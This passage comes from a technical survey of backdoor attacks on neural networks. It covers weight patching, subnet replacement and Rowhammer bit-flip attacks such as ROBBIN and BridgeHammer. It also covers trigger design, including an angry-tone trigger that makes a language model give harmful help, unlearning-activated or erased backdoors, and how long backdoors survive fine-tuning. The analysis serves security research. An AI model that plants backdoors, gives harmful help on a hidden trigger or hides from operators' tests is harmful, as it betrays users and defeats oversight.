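| Model's task | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attacker's answer on triggered inputs before | Attacker's answer on triggered inputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 96.54% | 95.73% | 54.07% | 97.26% |
| Reading handwritten digits | 99.24% | 98.24% | 8.93% | 98.60% |
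| Classifying CIFAR-10 images | 95.01% | 92.94% | 9.89% | 96.96% |
| Predicting a car's steering angle | 98.05% | 99.98% | 33.16% | 99.93% |

Two of these rows make the attack look more effective than it was. About half of the PDF files in the test were harmless, and the answer the attacker wanted for those files was also the correct one, so the rate was already 54% before the attack. The steering test counted any angle within 30 degrees of the target as correct, which is a very wide margin for a car.

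The image classifier is by far the largest of the models tested, with 45.9 million weights. In a further test, Costales and colleagues changed only 1,000 of them, spread over four layers. The attack success rate was 92.79%, and clean accuracy fell to 92.15%. The new values take up about 4 kilobytes, compared with 184 megabytes for the whole model. Very small patches did not always work. Changing ten neighbouring weights per layer made the digit classifier give the attacker's answer only 24.25% of the time and lowered its clean accuracy to 88.15%.

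An attacker with administrator rights could do many simpler things, such as stealing data or replacing the program. Costales and colleagues argue that a backdoor in the weights is harder to investigate than malicious code. Analysts can eventually work out what malicious code does, but they may never be able to tell what a few hundred altered weights do. The attack is therefore most useful when the attacker wants to influence a model's later decisions, for instance to make a malware detector let a particular file through.

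An intruder may also wait for weeks before acting, and the operator may have updated the model by then. Costales and colleagues expected that the attacker would then need new search values to find the weights, but did not consider this a major obstacle. In a system that keeps learning while in use, the patch could also stop working, because the attacker calculated it for the old weights. Costales and colleagues did not test this.

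### A backdoor that fits any model of the same design

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) describe a "subnet replacement attack" in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*. The attacker needs to know only the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of its layers and connections, not the values of its weights.

The attacker first trains a very narrow network, often just one channel wide, to detect the trigger. Let g(x) be its output for an ordinary input x, and let g(x + d) be its output when the trigger d is present. Training minimises:

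loss = average of [g(x)² + λ × (g(x + d) − a)²]

Here *a* is a large number, such as 20, and λ sets the relative importance of detecting the trigger. After training, the output is close to 0 for ordinary inputs and close to *a* for triggered ones.

The attacker then writes this detector over an equally narrow path through the victim's model and sets the connections between that path and the rest of the model to zero, so that neither interferes with the other. Finally, the attacker connects the detector's output to the score for the label they want. Suppose that label is "bird", and the model gives a photograph of a car a score of 8 for "car" and 2 for "bird". The detector adds almost nothing to the "bird" score for an ordinary photograph, so the answer is still "car". If the photograph contains the trigger, the detector adds 20, which raises the "bird" score to 22 and changes the answer to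 "bird".

Gu and colleagues found that training on poisoned data produced a small group of neurons dedicated to the trigger. Qi and colleagues in effect insert such a group directly. This reduces accuracy somewhat, because the model was using the path they overwrite. In tests on CIFAR-10, the median attack success rate was above 99% for all four architectures, but the loss of clean accuracy varied widely. It was 0.24 percentage points for VGG-16, a wide network with plenty of spare capacity, and 9.37 points for MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed for phones. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs with 1,000 labels, MobileNet-V2 lost 13.56 points.

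For each architecture in the CIFAR-10 tests, Qi and colleagues attacked ten models they had trained from different random starting points. The attack worked on all of them because it does not depend on the weights it replaces. This is a significant advantage against a system that keeps learning. The prepared detector would still fit the architecture after an update, whereas a patch designed for particular weights would be out of date.

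The figures come from simulations in which Qi and colleagues edited the weights directly. They separately showed that the attack could run on Windows and Linux by intercepting the model file as it loaded, which changed the weights in memory but not the file on disk. The attacker still has to get a malicious program onto the machine. Qi and colleagues suggest bundling it with software people willingly install, such as a free video downloader.

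### Flipping bits without permission to write

Rowhammer lets an attacker change data in memory that they have no permission to write to. It exploits the physics of DRAM, the type of chip that most computers use for main memory. Each DRAM cell stores one bit as an electric charge that slowly leaks away, so the chip refreshes its cells, typically every 64 milliseconds.

The cells lie in rows. When a program reads from a row, the chip activates that row, and the electrical disturbance makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. One activation does no harm, but if a program activates the same rows often enough between two refreshes, some nearby cells lose so much charge that their bits flip from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. An attacker can therefore change bits in a row that belongs to somebody else while accessing only their own data.

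To attack a model, the attacker needs its weights to be next to the attacker's own data in memory. Operating systems divide memory into pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and decide where each page goes. An attacker can influence that decision by freeing a chosen page just before the system needs one for the model, a technique called memory massaging.

The change is also hard for the operating system to detect. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) explain in *An Optimization Perspective on Realizing Backdoor Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* that the system keeps a copy of a recently used file in memory and gives it to any program that opens the file. A flip happens in the hardware, so the system has no record of it and keeps supplying the altered copy. The file on disk is unchanged, and reloading the model from it removes the backdoor.

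Manufacturers have added protections to newer memory, such as error-correcting codes and extra refreshes for rows next to heavily used ones, but researchers have bypassed both.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. Many models store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The value is:

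weight = (−1)^sign × (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The number 0.75 has a sign of 0, a fraction of 0.5 and an exponent of 126, because 1.5 × 2^(−1) = 0.75. Flipping a single bit gives one of these results:

| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | 0.75000006 |
| Sign | −0.75 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | about 2.6 × 10^38 |

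Flipping the last bit of the fraction has no noticeable effect. Flipping the highest exponent bit makes the weight so large that its effect can outweigh everything else in the network. Someone planting a backdoor needs a change between these extremes, such as the one from 0.75 to 1.5.

Doubling one weight can be enough to plant a backdoor if the attacker designs the trigger around that weight. In an invented example, the weight connects a neuron near the end of the network to the attacker's label, and the correct label has a score of 10. On ordinary inputs the neuron's output is 0.2, so it adds 0.15 to the score for the attacker's label before the weight is doubled and 0.3 afterwards, and the model still gives the right answer. The trigger raises the neuron's output to 10, so the neuron adds 7.5 before the doubling, which is too little to win, and 15 afterwards, which is enough. The trigger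 supplies half of those 15 points without the doubling, so it would sometimes win on its own, on inputs where the correct label has a score below 7.5.

Other models store their weights as 8-bit integers to save space. Each integer lies between −128 and 127, and the model multiplies it by a fixed scale. With a scale of 0.01, a stored 5 means 0.05. Flipping the lowest bit gives 0.04, and flipping the highest gives −1.23. No single flip can produce an enormous weight, so this format limits both the damage from a stray flip and what an attacker can do with a deliberate one.

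### From 84 flips to one

Early research on these attacks tried to reduce the number of bit flips needed. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that planting a backdoor in ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, took 84 flips with an attack called TBT and 12 with its successor, ProFlip. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) then presented OneFlip, which needs one.

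The number of flips needed has fallen, but not quite as steeply as a direct comparison of these figures would imply. TBT and ProFlip attacked models with 8-bit weights, whereas OneFlip attacks models with 32-bit weights, where a flip in the exponent can have a larger effect. The figure for ProFlip may also belong to a different model. *Deep-TROJ* (Ahmed, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the same 12 flips for ResNet-18, a larger network despite its lower number, and 413 flips for TBT on that network. A later paper, *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025), closed the gap between the two formats, reporting an average attack success rate of 98.9% from one flip in models with integer weights.

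Ahmed and colleagues' own attack flips bits in memory addresses instead of in the weights. A program refers to its data by virtual addresses, and the operating system keeps a table that translates them into physical locations. If an attacker flips a bit in that table, the program reads from a different location without any sign that something is wrong. The model then uses the wrong block of weights.

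Redirecting addresses lets the attacker make a large change with very few flips, but the attacker cannot choose the new values freely, because each replacement must be a block that already exists in the model. Deep-TROJ searches for the blocks whose replacement would help the attack most, and adjusts the trigger at the same time to suit the available replacements. With five redirected addresses, its attack succeeded 99.07% of the time on ResNet-20, and clean accuracy fell from 92.41% to 92.27%. On a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, the success rate was 100% with almost no loss of accuracy.

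These results come from a mathematical model of the fault. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers flipped bits in address tables, but they do not report hammering a chip themselves. In their simulation, each address points to a block of 128 weights. A normal 4-kilobyte page holds 4,096 weights of 8 bits each, so redirecting a page would replace 32 times as many weights as in the simulation. That would presumably make it harder to preserve accuracy on clean inputs.

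### Attacking a model that is partly secret

All the bit-flip attacks above require the attacker to know every weight. Many companies build their products from a public model, called an encoder, that turns an image into a list of useful features, and a private model, called a decoder, that turns those features into an answer. *Tossing in the Dark* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents Groan, an attack designed for this arrangement. The attacker can read the encoder's weights and share the copy of it held in memory, but knows nothing about the decoder.

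The attacker sends images to the running service and uses the labels it returns to train a substitute for the decoder. Random images reveal little about where the real decoder switches from one label to another, so Groan selects more informative ones. It then alternates between adjusting the trigger to bring triggered images closer to the attacker's label and looking for bit flips in the encoder that push them further in the same direction.

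On average, Groan needed 48 bit flips, succeeded on 89.9% of triggered inputs and reduced clean accuracy by 3.1%. All of the experiments used DDR4 memory, a widely used generation with protection against Rowhammer, and the search covered only bits that could be flipped on the chip. The attack is weaker than the best simulated ones, but its assumptions are more realistic. The attacker still needs a small set of images similar to those the private decoder learned from.

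### Most bits cannot be flipped

The main objection to the research on flip counts is that much of it assumed an attacker could flip any bit, when very few memory cells are vulnerable to Rowhammer. Roy and colleagues cite a figure of 0.05%, and Tol and colleagues measured 0.036% on an older DDR3 chip. The vulnerable cells are in different places on every chip, even chips of the same model from the same factory.

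An attack that needs two particular bit flips on the same page of memory is much harder than one that needs a single flip. As a rough estimate, suppose 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable and that they are spread evenly. Each vulnerable cell flips in only one direction, so the chance that a particular bit will flip the way the attacker wants is about 1 in 4,000. An attacker with 100,000 pages to choose from would find about 25 that suit a single flip. If the attack needs two flips on the same page, the chance falls to 1 in 16 million, and the attacker would probably find no suitable page.

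This rules out TBT as Roy and colleagues describe it. ResNet-20 with 8-bit weights occupies 66 pages, so some pages would need more than one of the 84 flips. Tol and colleagues instead searched for a backdoor that needs only about one flip per page. They report a 94% attack success rate and clean accuracy above 91% on ResNet-20 with ten flips.

Finding a page with the right vulnerable cell is not enough, because hammering that page also flips its other vulnerable cells. In the example above, about half of the 16 cells already hold the value they would flip to, so roughly eight unwanted flips remain. If the weights are 32-bit numbers, each unwanted flip has about a 1 in 32 chance of hitting the highest exponent bit of some weight. The chance that at least one of the eight flips makes a weight enormous is therefore about 22%.

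Roy and colleagues measured this effect by running OneFlip on three DDR4 memory modules from different manufacturers. The share of vulnerable pages was 7.1% in module A, 36.7% in module B and 60.9% in module C. Without an attack, ResNet-20 had an accuracy of 90.21% and VGG-16 had an accuracy of 93.34%.

| Model and memory module | Clean accuracy after OneFlip | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
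| ResNet-20, module B | 77.7% | 83.2% |
| ResNet-20, module C | 64.2% | 66.7% |
| VGG-16, module A | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| VGG-16, module B | 52.5% | 85.6% |
| VGG-16, module C | 66.7% | 70.1% |

OneFlip did well on ResNet-20 with module A, where few other cells could flip by accident. In the other cases, the model got a quarter to a half of ordinary images wrong, so the backdoor was hardly hidden. Roy and colleagues were testing a competing method and chose the trigger's size and the intensity of the hammering, so the results may not show OneFlip at its best. They do show that the number of planned flips is a poor guide to what happens in the chip.

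### Designing the backdoor around the chip

In ROBBIN, the attack that Roy and colleagues propose, the attacker designs the attack around every bit that will flip in a memory page. The attacker first hammers the victim's memory to map which cells flip, and in which direction. This works because, after enough hammering, the same cells flip each time.

The attacker then has to decide which page of weights to place on which page of memory. ROBBIN gives each pairing a score:

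score = sum over all bits that would flip of (sensitivity of the loss to that weight × importance of that bit)

The loss here is low when triggered inputs receive the attacker's label. The score measures how large a pairing's effect might be, but not whether it would help the attacker, and it ignores interactions between flips. For each page of weights, ROBBIN therefore tests each of the highest-scoring pairings by applying all of its flips to a copy of the model. It keeps the pairing that raises the attack success rate most without pushing clean accuracy below a set limit. ROBBIN repeats this with the next page until the backdoor is strong enough.

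On all three modules, the attack success rate was close to 90% for both ResNet-20 and VGG-16, and clean accuracy stayed above 83%. ResNet-20's clean accuracy fell to about 85%, from 90.21% with 32-bit weights and 90.73% with 8-bit weights. VGG-16 with 8-bit weights lost less, falling from 93.56% to an average of about 91.4%.

ROBBIN uses far more bit flips than ProFlip or OneFlip need. On ResNet-20 with 8-bit weights it made 70 to 86, about as many as TBT requires, but the chip could produce all of ROBBIN's. The long effort to reduce the number of flips was partly misdirected, since an attacker can use many flips if the chip produces them anyway.

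The headline success rate overstates what the flips achieve, because the trigger alone often fools the model, as an adversarial example would. Roy and colleagues also tested a defence that keeps the weights off vulnerable pages, which leaves the attacker with only the trigger. On module B, the success rate against ResNet-20 fell from 95% to 62% with 8-bit weights, and from 90% to 49% with 32-bit weights, so the flips added 33 and 41 percentage points. Roy and colleagues confirm that the trigger has this effect on an undamaged model. The trigger is a 10-by-10-pixel patch that covers about a tenth of a 32-by-32-pixel image.

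Roy and colleagues also tried ROBBIN on ResNet-50, a deeper network. On ImageNet, they report an attack success rate of 97.7%, with clean accuracy falling from 88.8% to 84.9%. The initial 88.8% is surprisingly high, since Ahmed and colleagues give 75.84% for the same architecture on ImageNet. The two papers may have used different measures or subsets of the images, so their ImageNet results are not directly comparable.

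### Memory shared with a graphics processor

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), not on a computer's central processor. An integrated GPU shares the computer's main memory, whereas a separate graphics card has its own. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) showed that a program on the central processor can plant a backdoor in a model running on an integrated GPU.

BridgeHammer builds on ROBBIN, but the timing is harder. The attacker must move the chosen weights onto vulnerable pages after the software has prepared the model for the GPU but before the GPU can access those weights. They must then hammer the pages before the model handles its first input. The attacker tracks the victim program's progress through tiny differences in how long shared code takes to load, and pauses the program twice to make the changes.

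Wang, Roy and Fei tested three networks on CIFAR-10, each with 8-bit and 32-bit weights, on one Intel desktop processor. The attack success rate averaged 88.9%. Accuracy on clean inputs averaged 86.3%, compared with about 92% for the undamaged models. The loss was half a percentage point for VGG-16 with 8-bit weights but 11 points for ResNet-50 with 32-bit weights, which is a lot for a backdoor, since a backdoor is supposed to leave performance on clean inputs nearly unchanged.

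BridgeHammer also assumes that the attacker can pause the victim's program. On Linux, an ordinary user can normally pause only their own programs, so the attacker would need to share the victim's account or have higher privileges. Someone with that much access might be able to alter the model more easily, as Costales and colleagues did. The experiment shows that changes made from the central processor reach the GPU, but it is weaker evidence that one customer of a shared server could attack another.

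ROBBIN does not require the attacker to pause anything, but the attacker's program must run on the same physical machine as the model and share its memory chips. The attacker must also know the model's weights and have already mapped the vulnerable cells of those particular chips. The map becomes useless if the operator moves the model to another machine. An openly available model that runs for months on the same shared server could meet these conditions. A company that keeps its weights secret and runs them on its own machines would be much harder to attack, unless the attacker is an insider or has already broken in.

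### Graphics cards and language models

Rowhammer also works on the memory of separate graphics cards. Wang, Roy and Fei cite GPUHammer, a 2025 attack of this kind. Planting a backdoor is harder than causing bit flips, because the attacker must put particular weights on particular memory cells. The software that controls GPUs hides the physical location of data, which makes this placement much harder. According to Wang, Roy and Fei, earlier Rowhammer backdoors all targeted models running on central processors.

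There is also little evidence about large language models. Nearly all the experiments above used image classifiers, where the payload is a single wrong label. Roy and colleagues cite TrojBits, a 2023 attack on transformer-based language models, but they describe backdoors in such models as an emerging area and leave them to future work, as do Groan's developers.

Large language models may be easier or harder to attack than results from small classifiers suggest. A language model with 7 billion 8-bit weights would fill about 1.7 million memory pages, compared with 66 for ResNet-20, so an attacker would have many more combinations of weights and vulnerable cells to choose from. But searching them would take much more computing power, because ROBBIN has to run the model again for every pairing it tests. Making a model write insecure code is also harder than changing a classifier's label, which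 only requires one score to overtake another. The model has to choose a whole series of words correctly while the damaged weights affect every step.

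## Who chooses the trigger, and who can set it off?

An attacker who plants a backdoor by flipping bits in a model's weights still has to get the trigger into the model's input. Few attackers have all four kinds of control over a trigger: choosing what it is, placing it in an input later, deciding when the backdoor starts to respond to it, and changing it after planting the backdoor. In the MINJA attack on a medical agent, the trigger had to be a patient number the hospital had already assigned, and the attacker relied on a doctor to type it.

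### Getting the trigger into an input

Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor in a model that checks sensor readings inside a locked factory, and the trigger is a pattern of readings that never occurs naturally. The backdoor is useless unless the attacker can tamper with a sensor. The same kind of backdoor in a spam filter would be easy to trigger, because anyone can send an email.

An attacker who cannot reach the system again can choose a trigger that other people will supply. Sun and colleagues did this by using lines of code that programmers often write.

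The trigger's position in the input can also matter. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes a backdoored language model that seems to have forgotten certain material in ordinary tests, but a trigger brings the material back. The trigger works at the start of the input and fails in the middle or at the end, because language models tend to direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens. An attacker who can only add a sentence to a document that an application places after its own instructions presumably could not use this backdoor.

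### Secret triggers and common ones

How often a backdoor goes off depends on how common its trigger is:

payloads per day = inputs per day × share of inputs with the trigger × attack success rate

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and has a backdoor that works 90% of the time. If the trigger is a phrase that appears in one in 1,000 requests, innocent users set off the payload about 900 times a day. If the trigger is a string that only the attacker knows, only the attacker sets it off, about nine times in every ten tries.

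The common phrase is also much easier to find. If the operator tests the model on 5,000 ordinary requests, the chance that at least one contains the phrase is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. For a string that appears by accident in one request in ten million, the chance is about 0.05%. The operator would still have to recognise the payload, which is easy if it is gibberish but hard if it is a subtle flaw in code.

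A secret string has a different weakness. It looks odd to anyone who reads the training data. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared triggers by how much they raised the perplexity of the text around them. The made-up command "SUDO", a trigger from earlier research, raised it by 59%, compared with 2.7% for natural sentences chosen as triggers.

### A tone of voice as the trigger

The trigger in GREAT is any violent request made in an angry tone, whatever its wording. The backdoor is meant to make a language model give harmful help with such requests. The attacker can alter some of the preference data used to train the model, which is more access than an ordinary user has. To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds angry sentences to violent requests and swaps the preference labels so that the harmful answer is preferred.

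Training on only a few angry sentences might teach the model to respond only to those sentences, so Dutta and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to generate 4,700, covering different topics, dialects and levels of anger. They converted each sentence into an embedding, reduced the embeddings to the ten directions in which they varied most, and grouped similar ones together. They used the sentence nearest the centre of each group as a trigger, reasoning that a training step on one example most affects inputs whose gradients point in similar directions, so a typical sentence should influence many others.

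With 10% of the data poisoned, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 85.6% of violent requests that came with angry sentences it had not seen in training. The rate was 63.4% when the attacker picked the same number of angry sentences at random. The backdoor also worked on 86.9% of requests when the anger was about entirely new topics. In another test, a simulated user became angry after the model refused a violent request, and the model complied within three angry attempts 75% of the time.

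Dutta and colleagues also report 51.2% for a model trained with the SUDO trigger. They define the measure as the response to unseen angry sentences, so it doesn't show how well SUDO itself works. With SUDO in the request, that model gave harmful answers 87.4% of the time. The 51.2% suggests that anger often got harmful answers from a model that nobody had trained to respond to it. The GREAT model's rate was about 34 percentage points higher. It also gave harmful answers to 28.1% of normal inputs, almost the same as the SUDO model's 28.0%, so neither backdoor was fully confined to its trigger.

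An attacker who uses such a trigger never has to contact the system again, because angry users set it off. But, as when the trigger is a topic, the attacker cannot choose who sets it off or when. The backdoor may take longer to discover than one with another common trigger, since a person who wanted violent advice and got it is unlikely to complain. Safety testers may still find it, because they routinely make violent requests and some of them will sound angry.

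### How the route limits the choice

Poisoning the training data gives the attacker the widest choice of trigger. In *ReVeil*, Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2025) planted four triggers in image classifiers: a small checkerboard in one corner, a slight warping of the whole image, a change to its frequencies, and a reduction in its range of colours. In the settings they used, the checkerboard needed one poisoned image for every 100 clean ones, and the warping needed ten. An attacker who can only reverse other people's preferences can only use phrases already in the data as triggers.

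Attackers who flip bits usually have to fit the trigger to the weights. In ROBBIN and similar attacks, they compute a pattern of pixels that strongly affects the weights they can change on the chip. The pattern tends to look like noise, and a person would not produce it by accident. An attacker who can overwrite weights freely, as Qi and colleagues did, can pick the trigger first.

A trigger for an agent's memory must also make the agent retrieve the poisoned entry, and MemPoison's attacker had to search for one that did this reliably. A phrase that would trigger a backdoor in a model's weights could fail here if retrieval never matched it to the entry.

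### Switching a backdoor on with a deletion request

If the trigger is common, innocent users may set it off as soon as the attacker plants the backdoor. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the backdoor inactive at first, which also helps it pass the operator's tests. Accumulative poisoning also delays its damage, but it has no trigger, and the damage comes when the model trains on a particular batch.

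Several attacks create this delay with machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training examples from a model. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data deleted, and this right may extend to models trained on that data. The most reliable way to unlearn an example is to retrain the model without it. Faster methods adjust the existing weights to approximate the same result.

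In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022) add poisoned examples to the training data, along with a second set that masks their effect. The trained model behaves normally until the attacker asks the operator to delete the masking set. Once it is deleted, the poison takes effect.

A simple classifier shows why this is possible. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let f(x) be the model's score, and let the loss on an example be −y × f(x). The attacker adds a poisoned example and a copy with the opposite label:

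total loss from the pair = −y × f(x) + y × f(x) = 0

The pair has no effect on training, whatever the weights are. After the operator deletes the copy, −y × f(x) remains and affects training. Identical images with opposite labels would be easy to spot, so for neural networks Di and colleagues keep every label correct and change the pixels slightly. They choose the changes so that the poisoned images push the weights towards the wrong answer for the attacker's target, while the masking images push them towards the right one.

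In tests on CIFAR-10, the poison and the masking set were each 0.6% of the size of the clean data. Among runs where the poison worked, masking also worked at least 70% of the time for four network designs and about 30% of the time for two others. On two harder sets of photographs, the poison worked in 25% to 50% of a handful of runs, and the complete attack worked in roughly 20% to 38%. Di and colleagues note that an attacker can test the attack on a private copy and deploy only a version that works.

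One attack makes a model misclassify a single image, such as an indecent picture of a politician that a moderation system should block. It does not plant a backdoor, because no trigger can transfer the effect to other images. It also requires the gradients of a trained model, which an outsider normally lacks.

Later attacks plant a true trigger. An early example appears in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2023). Huang, Mao and Zhong (2024) improved on it in *UBA-Inf* with masking images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. The attacker refines these images on a substitute model and so doesn't need access to the victim's weights. On CIFAR-10, deleting 200 masking images raised the attack success rate from 21.94% to 100%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 93%. With faster, approximate unlearning, the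 success rate still rose above 80%. However, the method depends on the underlying trigger, and one of the four they tried had a success rate of only 5.15% on traffic signs after deletion.

In ReVeil, the attacker needs no substitute model or extra data. They make masking images by adding a little random noise to images with the trigger and keeping the correct labels. They use five masking images for every poisoned one. The table shows the average attack success rate across the four triggers.

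| Dataset | Poison alone | Poison with masking images | After deleting the masking images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.06% | 17.89% | 99.31% |
| Traffic signs | 97.56% | 6.62% | 96.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.65% | 9.24% | 93.75% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 95.96% | 11.57% | 95.23% |

The size of the drop makes sense if the two sets compete over what the trigger means. In a logistic model with one weight for the trigger, like the earlier worked example, P poisoned examples push that weight up and M masking examples push it down. If p is the probability of the attacker's label on a triggered input, the pushes balance when P × (1 − p) = M × p, which gives:

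p = P / (P + M)

With five masking examples for each poisoned one, p is about 17%. With equal numbers, p is 50%, and Alam and colleagues measured rates of 52% to 63% on CIFAR-10. The agreement is only suggestive, because the formula gives a probability for each input, while the experiments count final labels. With the more careful design in UBA-Inf, Huang and colleagues got the rate down to about 22%, even though they used at least twice as many poisoned images as masking ones, for which the formula would predict 67% or more.

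ReVeil is simple, but it needs many images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the checkerboard trigger takes about 500 poisoned images and 2,500 masking ones, and the warping trigger takes ten times as many of each. A user who submitted 30,000 images and then asked to withdraw 25,000 of them would be hard to overlook.

Checking deletion requests for suspicious examples may not be enough. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. spread a weak signal over several classes during training, then strengthen it by deleting examples that contain no poison. Alam and colleagues report in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (2024) that selective deletion can create a backdoor without poisoning any data, if the attacker can query the model and optimise the trigger to suit it. In federated learning, *BadFU* (2025) uses one participant's deletion request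 to put a backdoor into the shared model.

All of these attacks depend on the operator removing deleted data from the model as well as from storage. Huang and colleagues note that companies including OpenAI and Meta accept deletion requests for their AI products, but a company can accept a request without changing any weights. An operator who regularly retrains from stored data would remove the deleted examples from the model anyway, since the next round of training would not include them.

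### Switching it off again

*Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses deletion in the opposite way. After using the backdoor, the attacker asks the operator to delete some of the poisoned examples so that an investigator finds a normal model. The attacker designs the trigger on a private copy of the model, simulating both the planting and the deletion to find a pattern that works well before the deletion and poorly after it.

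These two aims conflict. With one unlearning method, deleting 250 images from CIFAR-10 cut the attack success rate from 98.36% to 25.12% and clean accuracy from 94.34% to 90.05%. With another, the success rate fell to 4.42% and clean accuracy to 82.93%. A sudden 11-point loss of accuracy would draw attention to the deletion, although much of the loss seems to come from the unlearning method, which also lowered accuracy in models with other backdoors. A weaker backdoor, planted with a tenth as much poison, was easier to remove, with its success rate falling from 69.73% to 5.34%.

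### Changing the trigger afterwards

Once a rule is in a model's weights, the attacker generally has to plant another one to get a new trigger. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, avoid this with an attack called AnyDoor, which leaves the weights alone. It targets models that answer questions about images. The attacker computes one pattern of visual noise that works on almost any image, for instance as a thin border, and aims for two results:

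answer(image + noise, question) = the normal answer

answer(image + noise, question + trigger) = the attacker's text

The noise prepares the model, and a word in the question sets off the payload. The attacker can change the trigger or the payload by computing new noise, which takes 500 optimisation steps and requires the model's weights. The models in the experiments had public weights.

With a border six pixels wide, LLaVA-1.5 produced the attacker's sentence in response to 89.5% of questions with the default trigger. The average was 65.1% over ten randomly chosen pairs of trigger and payload, so the attacker's freedom to change them has limits. A command to delete an account, used as the payload, worked 46.5% of the time. The first of the two conditions held only loosely, since the model's answers to questions without the trigger scored 45.1 against the reference answers, on a scale where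 100 means identical wording.

Lu and colleagues call this a backdoor because the attacker sets it up at one time and activates it at another, whereas with an ordinary adversarial example both happen at once. It is an adversarial example by Gu and colleagues' distinction, since the model is unchanged. Which term fits better depends on where the noise is. If the attacker uploads a doctored image along with the question, nothing remains in the system afterwards, and "backdoor" is the wrong word. If the attacker sticks the pattern onto a robot's camera, as Lu and colleagues imagined but did not try, every image the robot takes will carry it, and anyone who knows the trigger word can use it. The backdoor is then in the robot but not in its model, so reloading the model from a clean file would not remove it.

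## How long does a planted backdoor last if the model keeps learning?

A backdoor in a model's weights can disappear even if nobody has noticed it, because later updates change the weights it depends on, whereas a pattern stuck to a robot's camera works until somebody removes it. In some experiments a single clean update disabled the backdoor. In others the attack still worked almost every time after the model had learned 34 more tasks. But most of the attackers whose backdoors survived this well controlled part of the training process, and an outsider attacking a running service does not have that control.

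### Why clean data may or may not erase a backdoor

Call the loss on triggered inputs paired with the attacker's label the backdoor loss. The approximation that explained accumulative poisoning also gives the effect of one clean update on it:

change in backdoor loss ≈ − learning rate × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

A negative product therefore means that clean training weakens the backdoor, and a positive one means that clean training strengthens it.

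Suppose a triggered input has a 90% chance of producing the payload, a loss of about 0.105. The chance falls to 50% when the loss reaches 0.693. If the learning rate is 0.01 and the dot product of the clean and backdoor gradients is −0.02, each clean update adds 0.0002 to the loss, so the fall takes about 2,900 updates. With a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 290. With the original learning rate but a starting chance of 99%, it takes about 3,400. In a real network the dot product changes as the weights move, so these numbers only illustrate how the backdoor's lifetime depends on the learning rate, its initial strength, and how far clean training conflicts with it.

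The earlier logistic example, with its half-life of about 69,000 updates, had no such conflict, because clean data never contained the trigger. In a neural network, the conflict arises because the backdoor shares weights with ordinary behaviour. A common trigger adds to the conflict. Clean data will sometimes contain the trigger alongside the right answer, which trains the model to drop the backdoor. Other things being equal, a secret trigger should therefore outlast a common one.

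### Models that their operators fine-tune regularly

Li and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of how long backdoors last in evolving models in a 2022 study. They define a backdoor's survivability as the number of updates after the poisoning stops for which the attack success rate stays above a threshold. They set the threshold at 50%. If the rate after four successive clean updates is 90%, 71%, 55% and 43%, the survivability is 3. They followed each backdoor for 14 updates, so 14 is the highest possible score.

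They trained a small image classifier on half of a dataset and fine-tuned it on the other half. They did this with the slowly rotating digits described earlier and with CIFAR-10 photographs whose colours shifted. The attacker poisoned 10% of the data once, either for the initial training or for the first update, using a visible patch, a faint overlaid image or a slight warping of the picture. All three backdoors faded over the later updates, while accuracy on clean images held steady.

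Backdoors from the initial training usually lasted longer than those planted through an update. Li and colleagues suggest this is because full training spreads the backdoor more widely through the network. Someone attacking a live system can only poison updates, so their backdoors would usually fade sooner. More visible triggers also lasted longer, and the warping trigger, the hardest to see, faded soonest.

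Backdoors also disappeared sooner when the data drifted faster, because the model had to change more to keep up. A backdoor therefore lasts longer in a service whose data hardly changes than in one whose data changes quickly, at least if both keep training at the same rate.

More surprisingly, poisoning a larger share of the data did not always make the backdoor last longer. Li and colleagues prove that, for a simple loss function with a single lowest point, enough clean fine-tuning always removes the backdoor. If the clean and poisoned losses curve equally strongly, the number of updates in their bound is proportional to the poisoned share of the data, so doubling that share doubles the bound. In the real networks, survival improved as the share rose from a low level, then fell beyond a certain point and eventually reached zero. They leave the reason open.

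Learning rate had the largest effect of anything the operator controls. When Li and colleagues raised it from 0.005 to 0.5, survivability fell to zero for every attack. Keeping it that high also made the model less accurate. After 15 updates, accuracy was 91% instead of 99% on digits and 60% instead of 92% on CIFAR-10. A schedule that rose to 0.5 and then fell to zero within each update avoided nearly all of this loss, with final accuracies of 99% and 91%. In most cases the backdoor still did not survive one update. Training for four times as long at the usual low rate helped much less.

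These results come from two small image datasets with artificial drift. They show that ordinary updates can remove a backdoor that wasn't designed to survive them, but we can't use them to predict how long a backdoor would last in another system. An attacker who expects the updates can also prepare for them.

### How protection against forgetting can protect a backdoor

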